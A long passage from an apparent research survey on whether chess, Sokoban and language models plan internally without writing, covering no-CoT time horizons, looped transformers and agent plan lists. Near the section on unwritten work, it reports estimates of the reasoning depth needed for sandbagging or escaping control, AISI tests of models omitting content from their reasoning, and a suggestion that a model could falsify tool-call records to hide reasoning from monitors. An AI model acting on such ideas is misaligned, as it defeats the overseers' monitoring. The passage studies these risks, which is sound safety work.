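A later study by some of the same researchers examined the network's parameters directly and changed that picture. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that particular parts of the state, which they call path channels, each stand for movement in one direction. High activation at a square means that a box there will move that way. The network builds a route in four stages, which overlap in time:

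1. It activates short pieces of path next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. It extends these pieces a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It turns a corner mainly when it cannot continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. This spreads back along a blocked path and removes its last few steps, so that an alternative can take over.
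4. If two paths require a box to leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the more strongly activated one wins.

In a level with two equally good routes, the network's representations of both were active at first, and one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

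This meets most of the 2024 definition of search, since the network represents alternative paths and selects between them. However, its evaluation is crude because the activations do not encode path length. The network tends to select a short path only because the path's two ends meet sooner.

The stored state also matters. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the path channels' state from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute it from the board, the success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other channels. Leela, by contrast, can play well without any memory because it can recompute its line of moves from each new board.

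### Search and recognition in move prediction

A network that predicts good moves does not have to work out future moves. The transformers in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) learned from 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Without any search program, the largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people. *Stop Regressing* (2024) changed how a network of this kind represents the evaluations during training. On chess puzzles, its largest network closed the gap with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, when AlphaZero ran 400 search simulations.

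Stockfish took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computation to produce the evaluations. The network learned from the results of that search, but it could have done so without learning to search, by recognising strong moves from the arrangement of the pieces. Leela's training on search records also leaves open whether it searches internally, although *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) distinguishes such training from training on an engine's values.

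Recognition can replace very long calculations. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that correctly evaluated a "fortress", a position that the weaker side can defend indefinitely, and found the only move that held the draw. A player can recognise a fortress without following any line of play to its end, so a correct judgement about the distant future doesn't prove that a network has planned that far ahead.

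Other networks learn only from games that people have played. *Chessformer* (2026) describes two such projects, Maia and Allie, which predict human moves. Allie is closer to a language model because it reads the sequence of moves and predicts the next one. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) trained GPT-2 on written game records, and the model produced plausible moves. This is weak evidence of look-ahead, since a model can produce plausible moves by learning which moves usually follow one another.

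*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 relies on deeper layers when it imitates stronger players. The paper compares this with evidence that human experts plan further ahead. The deeper layers could instead be doing more refined pattern recognition, so finding out whether Maia-3 looks further ahead would require tests on future moves like those on Leela.

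Cruz could not determine whether Leela's behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, but the two can overlap. A network that recognises a familiar sacrifice is also looking ahead if the pattern includes the rook move that follows and disrupting that move changes the decision. The experiments on Leela support this kind of look-ahead. They do not show a general search that reliably examines every option, and the missed checkmates are good evidence against one.

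### What carries over to language models

Jenner and colleagues say that their results do not allow immediate conclusions about language models. The results do show that a transformer can learn to use future moves within one forward pass, which refutes Newport's general claim about feedforward networks.

Games make look-ahead unusually easy to learn. The board contains everything the network needs to know, and the rules never change, whereas a language model has to work out the situation from text that may leave out something important. Leela's squares can also exchange information with one another in every layer, while each token in a typical language model can use only earlier ones.

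Leela's training also differs from that of most language models, because it learned from the results of a search, which next-token prediction on ordinary text rarely provides. The Sokoban network is a better comparison for language models that have had reinforcement learning, because it learned to plan internally from rewards for outcomes, without examples of plans. But Bush and colleagues trained their network on 250 million steps of a single game and leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

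The Sokoban result is hard to apply to language models mainly because the Sokoban network has a recurrent state that it can keep updating. It can revise a path many times without outputting anything, whereas an ordinary transformer cannot overwrite its cache and has a limited number of layers. Recurrence may not be essential for shorter plans, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without it.

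The missed checkmates may be the most useful warning for people who test language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a language model's intermediate layers contained a correct answer that later layers replaced, for example to agree with the user. If the same can happen to plans, a model that fails a planning puzzle may still have found the solution in its intermediate layers.

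## How many steps a model can work out without writing

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of unwritten steps, which are parts of a longer computation that it does without producing tokens for them. The theory doesn't give this limit, so researchers measure it by having a model answer without writing anything first and making the problem longer until the model fails.

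The number of steps a model can work out without writing matters because a new plan usually requires several dependent steps. A model that can manage only three has to write its plan down, recall one from training, or go without a plan.

### Star graphs with longer arms

The star graph, where Bachmann and Nagarajan's models did no better than guessing, suits this kind of test because nothing near the centre shows which arm leads to the target. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models only for the first point on the route from the centre to the target. They count each connection on the route as one step, so the arm 5-7-4-8-3 has four steps. A model working backwards from 3 needs three look-ups to reach 7. They left out two-step arms, where the answer is the point next to the target.

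Each model trained on arms of a single length, starting with three steps. If it passed, a fresh copy trained on arms one step longer. A model passed if it scored higher than guessing could explain for at least one number of arms between two and ten. Passing therefore shows some ability at that length, though it may be far from reliable.

| Model | How it learned the task | Longest arm passed |
|---|---|---|
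| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

GPT-5.4 ran with its hidden reasoning switched off. OpenAI doesn't let customers train this model further. For the other large models, further training worked at least as well as examples in the prompt, so GPT-5.4 might learn more than seven steps with further training.

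The small transformer's success with three steps fits the earlier failures, because Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms had four steps by this count. The small transformer also failed on four-step arms, even with extra layers or attention heads. Larger models mainly handled more arms rather than longer ones. Qwen 2.5-7B perfectly solved graphs with ten arms of three steps, which the small transformer could not learn at all, but it failed on every graph with four-step arms.

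### Discovering a method and carrying it out

Models trained on five-step arms also beat guessing on arms of six, seven and eight steps, while models trained directly on those lengths never did. The networks evidently had enough layers for eight steps but could not learn the method from eight-step problems alone. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis therefore distinguish between discovering a procedure and executing it.

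The method is hard to discover because the model gets no credit for a partly correct search, as in the earlier example with a thousand combinations of operations. Once the model has found the method on a shorter arm, it only has to repeat the same look-up to handle a longer one.

Trained models are also limited in how many steps they can execute. When they failed on longer arms, they often named a point further along the correct arm, such as 4 where the answer was 7. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors, as one would expect if the model worked backwards and stopped too soon.

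Writing out the steps removed most of the difficulty. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained models to write the route backwards before answering, the models solved arms of 20 steps, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates. In another experiment, they taught the small transformer to write its steps, then gradually removed those steps from the training examples. It then solved six-step, two-armed graphs perfectly without writing, twice the length it had learned to solve without being taught the steps.

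In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with only six layers to search much deeper. The network had to name the next point on a route to the goal, in graphs with up to 41 points and more varied shapes than a star. They spread the training problems evenly over search depths of up to 20 steps, and the network became nearly perfect at every depth. A network trained on randomly generated graphs did badly at greater depths, because most such graphs can be solved by looking one or two steps ahead. A third network, trained on depths of up to 12, could also solve problems at depths 13 and 14, but no deeper.

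Saparov and colleagues found that a six-layer network worked on the whole graph in parallel. It couldn't search 20 steps ahead by taking one step per layer. At each point, the activations recorded which points could be reached from there. If the activations record that 5 leads to 7 and 7 leads to 4, one layer can combine these into a two-step route from 5 to 4. The next layer can join two such routes into one of four steps, so the distance can double with every layer. The cup-swapping problem has the same kind of shortcut.

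In theory this takes a transformer a very long way. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) includes a proof that a transformer with k layers can look ahead

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps, for any k of at least 3. Eight layers are enough for 33 steps, and 36 layers for more than eight billion. The width of the network has to grow in proportion to the number of points in the graph.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis attribute the difference between their results and those of Saparov and colleagues to the mixture of problem lengths in training. A model that sees short problems along with long ones can learn one look-up, then two, and so on. This explanation seems right, and it makes the ceiling of five or seven steps less general than it first appears. Ordinary training texts presumably contain easy and hard versions of many problems, so they are closer to the mixture than to a training set of only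 eight-step arms.

But even with graded training, Saparov and colleagues found that a network of fixed size became less likely to learn the task as the graphs grew. Larger networks didn't reliably learn with less training. When the network could search in written steps, it needed only three layers, though large graphs remained hard. The main experiments let each token attend to later tokens, which language models can't do, but the researchers saw the same trouble with larger graphs when they switched to the usual language model design.

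### Measuring unwritten work in human time

Few problems outside such puzzles have a known number of steps, so *Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, measured tasks by how long they take people. A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model solves 50% of the time without any chain of thought.

To estimate it, researchers collect questions, judge how long each would take a person, and make the model answer immediately. They then fit a curve to the results. After correction for lucky guesses, the curve has the form

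p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person would need, p(t) is the model's chance of success, s is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

*Think Fast* estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3.0 minutes, with an uncertainty interval from less than a minute to about an hour. Rohan Subramani, who has run similar tests, says horizons had doubled about once a year until then. The study's median forecast was that horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028, with about 30 minutes expected by the end of the decade.

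The time a person takes on a task doesn't measure how many steps it involves. A person may spend ten minutes on a long multiplication or on remembering a formula, while a model may do either almost at once. Other problems take a person a minute but involve a dozen steps that each depend on the last. So a model with a three-minute horizon can't necessarily do every three-minute task in its activations.

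### The estimate for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached, or nearly reached, the level forecast for 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post by members of the *Think Fast* team, tested the model by telling it to give its answer as the first token. According to OpenAI's software, the model used no hidden reasoning tokens.

The tests were too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks. The curve for the 31 short-answer benchmarks became nearly flat, with s at about 0.28, so a task has to take a person about 150 times as long before the model's chance of success falls from 80% to 50%. The best fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the data were compatible with anything from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task.

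The researchers then added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the best fit to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Removing the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied gave about 9 minutes instead. They conclude that the horizon is "probably around 15-40 mins".

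The result depends heavily on how many hypothetical benchmarks they add. These are median estimates from repeated resampling of the data, so they differ somewhat from the best fits:

| Hypothetical benchmarks added | Human time for the shortest | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.2 hours |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 3 | 4 hours | 43 minutes |
| 10 | 2 hours | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 1 hour | 13 minutes |

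Astra presumably can't do four days of work without writing anything down. The number of benchmarks is arbitrary, though, and the researchers chose ten mainly to balance the ten that Astra had mastered. One reader objected that the fitted curve predicts some successes on the longer tasks. The researchers replied that we can learn little from the curve when a model has mastered so many of the tests, and they agree that they need longer ones.

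Mathematics offers a better check because the problems cover a wider range of difficulty. On competition problems, the post estimates Astra's horizon at about 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured mathematics separately, and its first estimate was 30 minutes. AISI returned to the subject in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached about 6. The jump in mathematics is therefore well supported, even though the right figure for all tasks together is uncertain.

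### Planning puzzles

Astra's gains extend to puzzles that require planning, but its horizons there are much shorter. The table gives the share of answers that were right without any written reasoning, and Astra's estimated horizon on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
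| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| Puzzle Baron logic puzzles | 3% | 35% | 1.6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

In the Tower of London puzzle, a player moves coloured balls between pegs to match a pattern. It resembles the Towers of Hanoi, which GPT-4 failed to solve in 2023. Astra nearly doubled GPT-5.5's score on the Tower of London and more than doubled its score on chess puzzles, so models can get better at looking ahead without writing.

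Sudoku scores hardly improved, and KenKen, which adds arithmetic to a similar number grid, remained very hard. In both, every number restricts what can go elsewhere, and a solver may have to try a number, follow the consequences and take it back. This probably requires a longer chain of dependent steps than Astra's layers allow, though the scores alone can't show that.

All six figures for Astra's horizon are uncertain, but the best fits for the puzzles are no longer than three minutes. The headline figure of 15 to 40 minutes depends heavily on mathematics and on tasks that Astra has mastered completely, so it is a poor guide to how far Astra can plan in its activations.

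One of the mastered tasks is similar to the star graph. Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without a mistake, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% on the same test. Tracing an arm of the star back from its target is also a chain of look-ups, so Astra might well get past the seven steps that GPT-5.4 managed. But it would first have to discover that it should start from the target, which models find hard.

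### Extra tokens that carry no information

Astra did better on some tests when the researchers added meaningless text (the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on) to the end of the prompt, even though the model still had to answer immediately. On competition mathematics, ten of these filler tokens raised the score by 2 percentage points, 100 by about 10 and 500 by about 12. Increasing the number to 1,000 brought no further gain.

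The researchers wrote the filler, so Astra can't have used it to record intermediate results. Like any longer prompt, it lets the model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence. At each extra position, the model can compute something different about the question, such as a separate case or a candidate answer, and attention at the last position can collect the results.

The effect of filler tokens varied a good deal between tests. On graduate-level science questions, 500 filler tokens raised scores by about 4 points. On a test of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points, and nobody has explained why. The gains in mathematics suggest that Astra was sometimes short of parallel computation as well as layers. They also mean that text can help a model think even if it contains none of the model's reasoning.

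### Questions with several hops

Subramani at first suspected that Astra's training data contained the test problems, because the jump seemed too large. To rule this out, he wrote new multi-hop questions, which require several facts in a row. He compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times.

One family of questions asks for a chemical element. Its atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, and the inventor gave his name to an airport. In the easiest version, the question says that the airport serves Belgrade. The harder versions make the model identify the city first:

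| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Through the longest river in Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Through the longest river in Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five hops when at least one needs a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. Each percentage comes from 50 runs, so the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the fall to 20% is too large to be.

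A person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes, according to Subramani. Astra fails most attempts at the hardest one, although it can solve competition problems that take people half an hour. Competition problems may contain more work that a transformer can do in parallel, while each hop depends on the result of the one before. If so, multi-hop questions are a better measure of how many consecutive steps a model can work out without writing. But Subramani's set is small and informal, and Astra may have answered some of the questions without going through every hop.

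### Running the same layers again

Before Astra's release, the news outlet The Information reported that it uses recurrent depth, running each token through the same layers more than once. Engineers also call such a model a looped transformer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 22 layers:

1. The network passes each token through layers 1 to 22, as any transformer does.
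2. It feeds the result back into layer 1 and runs all 22 layers again with the same parameters.
3. It uses the activations from the second pass to compute the probabilities for the next token.

The chain of computation is now 44 layers long, although the model stores parameters for only 22. The model uses about as much computation as an ordinary 44-layer model.

The second pass can also use facts stored in earlier layers. Suppose an ordinary model stores the fact linking Belgrade to its airport in layer 10, but doesn't work out that the city is Belgrade until layer 15. By then, the computation has already passed layer 10. A looped model sends the result through the layers again, so layer 10 can use it on the second pass. Subramani thinks this may be why looping helps so much with multi-hop questions.

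Looping adds computation per token but no memory beyond the text. The second pass doubles the size of the cache by storing its own keys and values, but these are determined by the text and the weights, just as the first pass's are. A looped model is therefore no better than an ordinary one at holding a freely chosen secret word in Hangman. It also differs from the network that plays Sokoban, which carries an updated state from one move to the next.

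Some experimental models carry more information from one token to the next. Raschka describes one from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, which mixes the final activations for each token into the input for the next. Its chain of computation can therefore grow with every token without passing through the text. A base model of this type with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems with no loss of accuracy, but the effect disappeared after instruction training.

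### What could explain Astra's gains

OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra is looped. Latent Space, a publication whose writers had early access to the model, calls it "lightly looped". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka considers looping highly likely but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit an ordinary model with twice as many layers. Another forum post, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, gives a guess of three or four passes through a fairly shallow stack of layers.

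Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes Astra's unwritten reasoning to greater general intelligence, not to recurrence or any training against written reasoning. He objects that this hardly explains it, because some specific mechanism must allow the extra steps. Raschka partly agrees with OpenAI. He calls looping "a tiny architectural tweak" and attributes Astra's performance mostly to better training methods and data.

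Experiments on smaller models suggest that looping helps. In one that Raschka describes, repeating a model's layers barely changed how much information it could memorise but improved its results on multi-step mathematics. This is what we would expect if, as Subramani explains, looping lets a model combine the same facts over more steps.

A factor of two in depth could also matter more than it sounds. According to the post on Astra's architecture, *Think Fast* found that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon. Doubling the layers would then multiply the horizon by

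2^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ 6.2

and GPT-5.5's 3 minutes would become about 19, well within the range estimated for Astra. This is only suggestive. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, and OpenAI has not said how deep GPT-5.5 is. The figure of 1.3 comes from a comparison of open models that differ in other ways too, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. But the calculation does show that a modest change in depth could account for much of the jump. OpenAI could test this by running Astra with fewer passes and repeating the measurements.

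More passes might let models work out many more steps without writing. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that the number of passes is a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. One research model with 3.5 billion parameters can make 64 passes through its four shared layers. With two layers before them and two after, that makes a chain of 260 layers. Its results on common-sense questions levelled off after about eight passes, though mathematics and programming benefited from more. Commercial developers may have less reason to use so many passes, since Nanbeige's developers found that a third was not worth the extra computation.

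### Whether short stretches of unwritten work add up

A model can't join separate stretches of unwritten planning into a longer one, because a conclusion reached in the top layer can't feed into further steps unless the model writes it down. One reader of the Astra estimate pointed out that an agent on a long task could repeat its unwritten planning any number of times. A thousand 20-minute stretches would total about eight 40-hour weeks of human work, but they would not amount to eight weeks of continuous unwritten planning. Looping makes each stretch longer, but the model still has to write down its conclusions to use them in the next stretch.

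A model could therefore follow a long plan that never appears in the text only if it could work the plan out again, in a few steps, whenever it needed it. Subramani guesses that deliberately doing badly on a test takes at most about three hops, that doing so undetected while people use many techniques to catch it would take more, and that escaping human control would take a great many.

Leaving a plan out of the text may itself also be difficult. AISI told models to omit specified content from their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep omitting it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

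However, a model that wanted to avoid oversight might not need to do all its planning without writing. The post on Astra's architecture suggests that it would only have to think of a way to falsify the record of its tool calls. It could then write out the rest of its reasoning inside those calls, where monitors would not see it. The post's guess is that twice GPT-4's depth is too little to devise a robust way to falsify the record, but that ten or twenty times might be enough.

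## Breaking a goal into steps in language model agents

A model has to write down its conclusions to use them in further planning, so agents on long tasks usually have a written plan. The sceptic's fourth premise is that an outside program holds this plan. Whether that counts against the model depends on how the model and the program divide the work.

### One task from start to finish

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent program for everyday tasks. In one example, a user with a slide deck about the language of flowers asks the agent to revise the text using Wikipedia, compare Eastern and Western meanings, add a photograph, delete one slide and update the conclusion.

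| Stage | What the program does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and list | Sends the request and asks for subtasks | Writes two: collect the material, edit the deck |
| First action | Runs the searches and saves the results | Requests searches and selects text and an image |
| Second action | Tries to run the edit | Requests the edit |
| Observation | Returns a file error | Reports that the second subtask failed |
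| Check | Sends back the original request with the results | Finds that the deck is missing and suggests how to produce it |
| Revised list | Starts a repair stage and runs the edits | Produces the deck |
| Second check | Sends the new results | Confirms that the edits and the image are there |

The program stores the list, runs the tools, and determines when to call the model and which text to include, but it does not work out what has to happen to the slides. Its designers had set the agent to split up a task, do the parts, check the result and repair it, in that order, so the check would have taken place even if the model had never planned one.

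### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Two programs made this kind of loop popular in the spring of 2023. AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, took a few goals from the user and then called GPT-4 repeatedly. Each time, GPT-4 had to write its thoughts, a short plan, some self-criticism and one command, such as a web search. BabyAGI, by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, kept a task list and cycled through three prompts: one to carry out the top task, one to add new tasks based on the result, and one to reorder the list.

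Both programs were better at producing plans than at finishing them. AutoGPT often repeated the same searches or started side tasks, and BabyAGI could add tasks faster than it completed them. Enthusiasts had taken the programs as evidence that a model needed only a list and a memory to work by itself, but sceptics could cite these failures to argue that GPT-4 couldn't plan even when given a list.

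Neither conclusion was well supported. The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, so an agent's earlier actions soon no longer fit in it. An agent could therefore make sensible plans and still repeat itself because it had no record of what it had already done.

### A crutch or a notebook

Agents may need a list of steps because the model cannot hold a plan internally, in which case an agent without its list would lose direction. Alternatively, the model may be able to plan, since it writes and revises the list, and use the list only to store the plan, as a person does with a shopping list.

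To tell these apart, researchers could stop an agent partway through a task and resume it several times from the same point. They would keep the list in some runs, and in others delete it, replace it with filler of the same length, or swap it for a different list. In some runs they would also remove the model's earlier reasoning, which may contain the plan too. Then they would make the next step fail.

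If an agent depends on a written list of steps because it can't plan without one, it should follow whatever list it finds and stall when there is none. If it uses the list only to record plans it can make itself, it should be able to write an equivalent list from the goal and the record of events so far, and to correct a bad one. Success at this would be evidence that the model can plan, but not that a plan had lasted in its activations, because the agent could have reconstructed the plan from the text.

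Several studies have run parts of this experiment.

### Removing the list or the program's checks

Zheng and colleagues tested OneDayAgent on 104 everyday tasks with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. They switched off the stage that splits up the task, the final check, or both:

| Stages in use | Score (maximum 1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 28 minutes |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38 minutes |
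| Final check only | 0.804 | 30 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 minutes |

The agent scored only slightly lower without its list of subtasks, and some of the difference could be chance, given the number of tasks. The choice of model mattered much more. The other four models scored between 0.613 and 0.743 with the full program, and GLM-5.2 scored higher than all of them even with both stages removed.

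Zheng and colleagues left the program's memory switched on throughout, because without it the agent ran out of context or lost its results and could not finish. This fits the notebook reading well, since the agent needed outside storage but an outside list helped only modestly. However, GLM-5.2 could still write a plan in its own reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that it managed without a written plan.

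*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) gives the program a larger role. The study compares its program with ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. The new program adds a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal on top. Before some actions, it prompts the model to judge whether the current goal still serves the task and whether it is possible yet. After repeated failures, it prompts the model to diagnose the problem. Depending on the answers, the program adds a missing step, tries again or returns to the goal below.

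In one task, the agent had to settle a shared dinner bill through the payment app Venmo. Its search for a contact failed because it had not logged in. The model judged that the goal was still right but was blocked, and the program put "log in" on top of the stack. The agent logged in, sent the payment and the requests, and passed all ten of the task's tests. With ReAct, the same model kept making unauthorised requests and passed one test.

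Liu, Kang and colleagues also removed one type of question at a time while keeping the stack. These are the success rates on 417 difficult tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps:

| Model | ReAct, no stack | Full program | No check before acting | No diagnosis after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% | 30.7% | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 31.7% | 29.5% | 26.6% |
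| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 60.0% | 52.5% | 51.6% |

The two stronger models did worse with a stack that had only one type of question than with no stack. A stored list evidently helps only when someone keeps it up to date, and here the model made the judgements needed to do that.

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained by far the most, from 36 tasks to 128, while GPT-4o gained only six. Qwen3.5-9B apparently had much of the ability it needed but did not use it until the program prompted it with the right question. This gives some support to the crutch reading, at least for weak models. However, with Qwen3.5-9B the full program used twice as many tokens as ReAct, so part of the gain may come from the additional thinking. The model also did not see the whole plan when it chose an action, because the program gave it the overall task and the current goal but not the rest of the stack.

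More elaborate prompting methods and agent designs do not reliably produce better plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compared six ways of prompting a model and three agent designs, none of which included a separate planner. It tested four models of the GPT-4o generation on 50 tasks with exact rules, so that software could check every action. Success varied more between models than between prompts or designs. Some prompting methods used up to 22 times as many tokens as a plain request, with no clear benefit.

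Models solved up to 78% of the solvable tasks when they wrote out a complete plan, but no more than 40% when they acted step by step. In the step-by-step version, they changed the state of the world much more often than they inspected it, and a single impossible action ended the run. This version should not have been harder, since an agent could read the task, write the whole plan and then carry it out. But these models lacked the planning ability to do so, and acting step by step gave them more opportunities to go wrong.

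### Changing the written plan

An agent can finish a task without following the plan it wrote. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that the agent may have memorised the solution or been lucky. Researchers therefore have to check what the agent does when the plan changes, as well as whether it succeeds.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, varied the plan given to SWE-agent, a program for fixing software bugs, across 21,120 runs. SWE-agent's instructions normally contain a human-written plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, change the code, and test the change. The researchers removed the plan, cut or added steps, changed their order, or repeated the plan every five steps of the run. They used four models and two collections of real bugs, mainly SWE-bench Verified.

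Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and a small coding model, Devstral, still followed much of the usual procedure and solved only slightly fewer problems. Two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to changing it. DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell substantially, even though it had not followed the plan closely when it had one.

The agents did worse with incomplete plans than with no plan. When the plan left out only the step of reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral took that step less often than they did on their own with no plan, and their success rates fell. DeepSeek-R1 also did very badly with incomplete plans, but it often formatted its tool calls incorrectly, so its failures may have had little to do with planning.

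The agents did not follow every change to the plan. When told to change the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral often still reproduced the bug first. Without the plan, GPT-5 mini solved 34 problems that it had not solved with it, though only four of these differences were consistent. In the cases the researchers examined, the plan had led a model to write a faulty test, and the model then kept changing the code to pass it. Repeating the standard plan improved the success of all four models.

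Written plans therefore influence agents strongly, but the agents also have procedures of their own. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues attribute these to training, which seems right because fixing bugs is a very common task with a standard method. A general method stored in the weights is more like a chess player's memory of an opening than a plan for a particular bug, so a task with no standard method would better test whether a model can replace a missing plan.

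### What the activations contain after a plan

In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) measured how much a written plan affects a model's activations later in a task. Their agents worked in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating some food and putting it on a table. Early in each task, the researchers asked the agent to list the physical actions it would take. They later replayed the same actions and observations with the request and the plan deleted, and compared the activations just before each action:

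difference = 1 − cos(h_with, h_without)

Here h_with and h_without are the activations at the last token in each version. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, so identical activations give a difference of zero.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference averaged 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second, so the plan's presence had much less effect once the agent had taken a step. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, which writes longer reasoning, the difference grew over time instead.

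The fall in Llama does not mean that it forgot the plan. After the first action, both versions contained the agent's thoughts, which often repeated parts of the plan. If the agent had written that it would heat the potato next, that step would remain in the text after the original list was deleted. The two versions also differed in length, and Mehta and Datta did not control for this with filler of the same length. Their method could answer the question about crutches and notebooks much better if it included that control and removed the thoughts from both versions.

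Another experiment tested what happens when a program deletes old messages to save space. Llama-3.1-70B completed 56.7% of runs with its full history and 22.0% when it kept only its instructions and the last four messages. Keeping the plan as well did not help: the model completed 20.7% of runs. A plan is of limited use to an agent that no longer has a record of which parts it has carried out or where it left things.

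Other researchers have searched an agent's activations for actions it has not yet taken. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as it navigated to a goal. The best probe predicted the next move 66.5% of the time and all five of the next moves in order 7.3% of the time. With four possible moves at each step, random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time and all five right about 0.1% of the time.

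Activations from before the model's written reasoning gave better predictions than those from after it for sequences of five or more moves, but worse predictions for shorter sequences. Perhaps the model starts with a rough idea of the route, then focuses on the next step as it reasons.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. An agent crossing an open space often makes the same move several times, so guessing that it will keep going straight could easily beat 0.1%. To find out whether the agent uses the information, researchers would have to change the route it represents, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

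### Early mistakes and explicit look-ahead

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* makes the strongest recent case that planning has to come from outside the model's ordinary reasoning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in it that step-by-step reasoning is a "greedy" way of choosing actions, because it picks whatever looks best at the moment:

choose the action a with the highest score r(s, a)

Suppose one road scores 5 and leads nowhere, while a second scores 1 and leads to a third road that scores 10. A greedy traveller takes the first road and ends with 5. A traveller who looks one step further adds up the scores and takes the second road, for a total of 11.

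Beam search keeps several partial routes instead of one, but this may not help. A search that keeps two routes will drop the good one if there is a second dead end that scores 4, and a search that keeps a hundred will drop it if there are a hundred high-scoring dead ends. Wang and colleagues prove that any fixed way of scoring single steps can fail this badly in some environment, however many routes the search keeps.

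The researchers tested the idea on questions that require an agent to follow links between facts. A question might ask where the director of a film was born. A link from the film to the country where it was shot looks relevant, but the agent needs the link to the director. The researchers gave each agent a set of links that always contained a route to the answer. They kept the model the same, usually Llama 3.1 8B, and changed only how the program used it to choose the next link. They called a link a trap if it looked best but led away from the answer.

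| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

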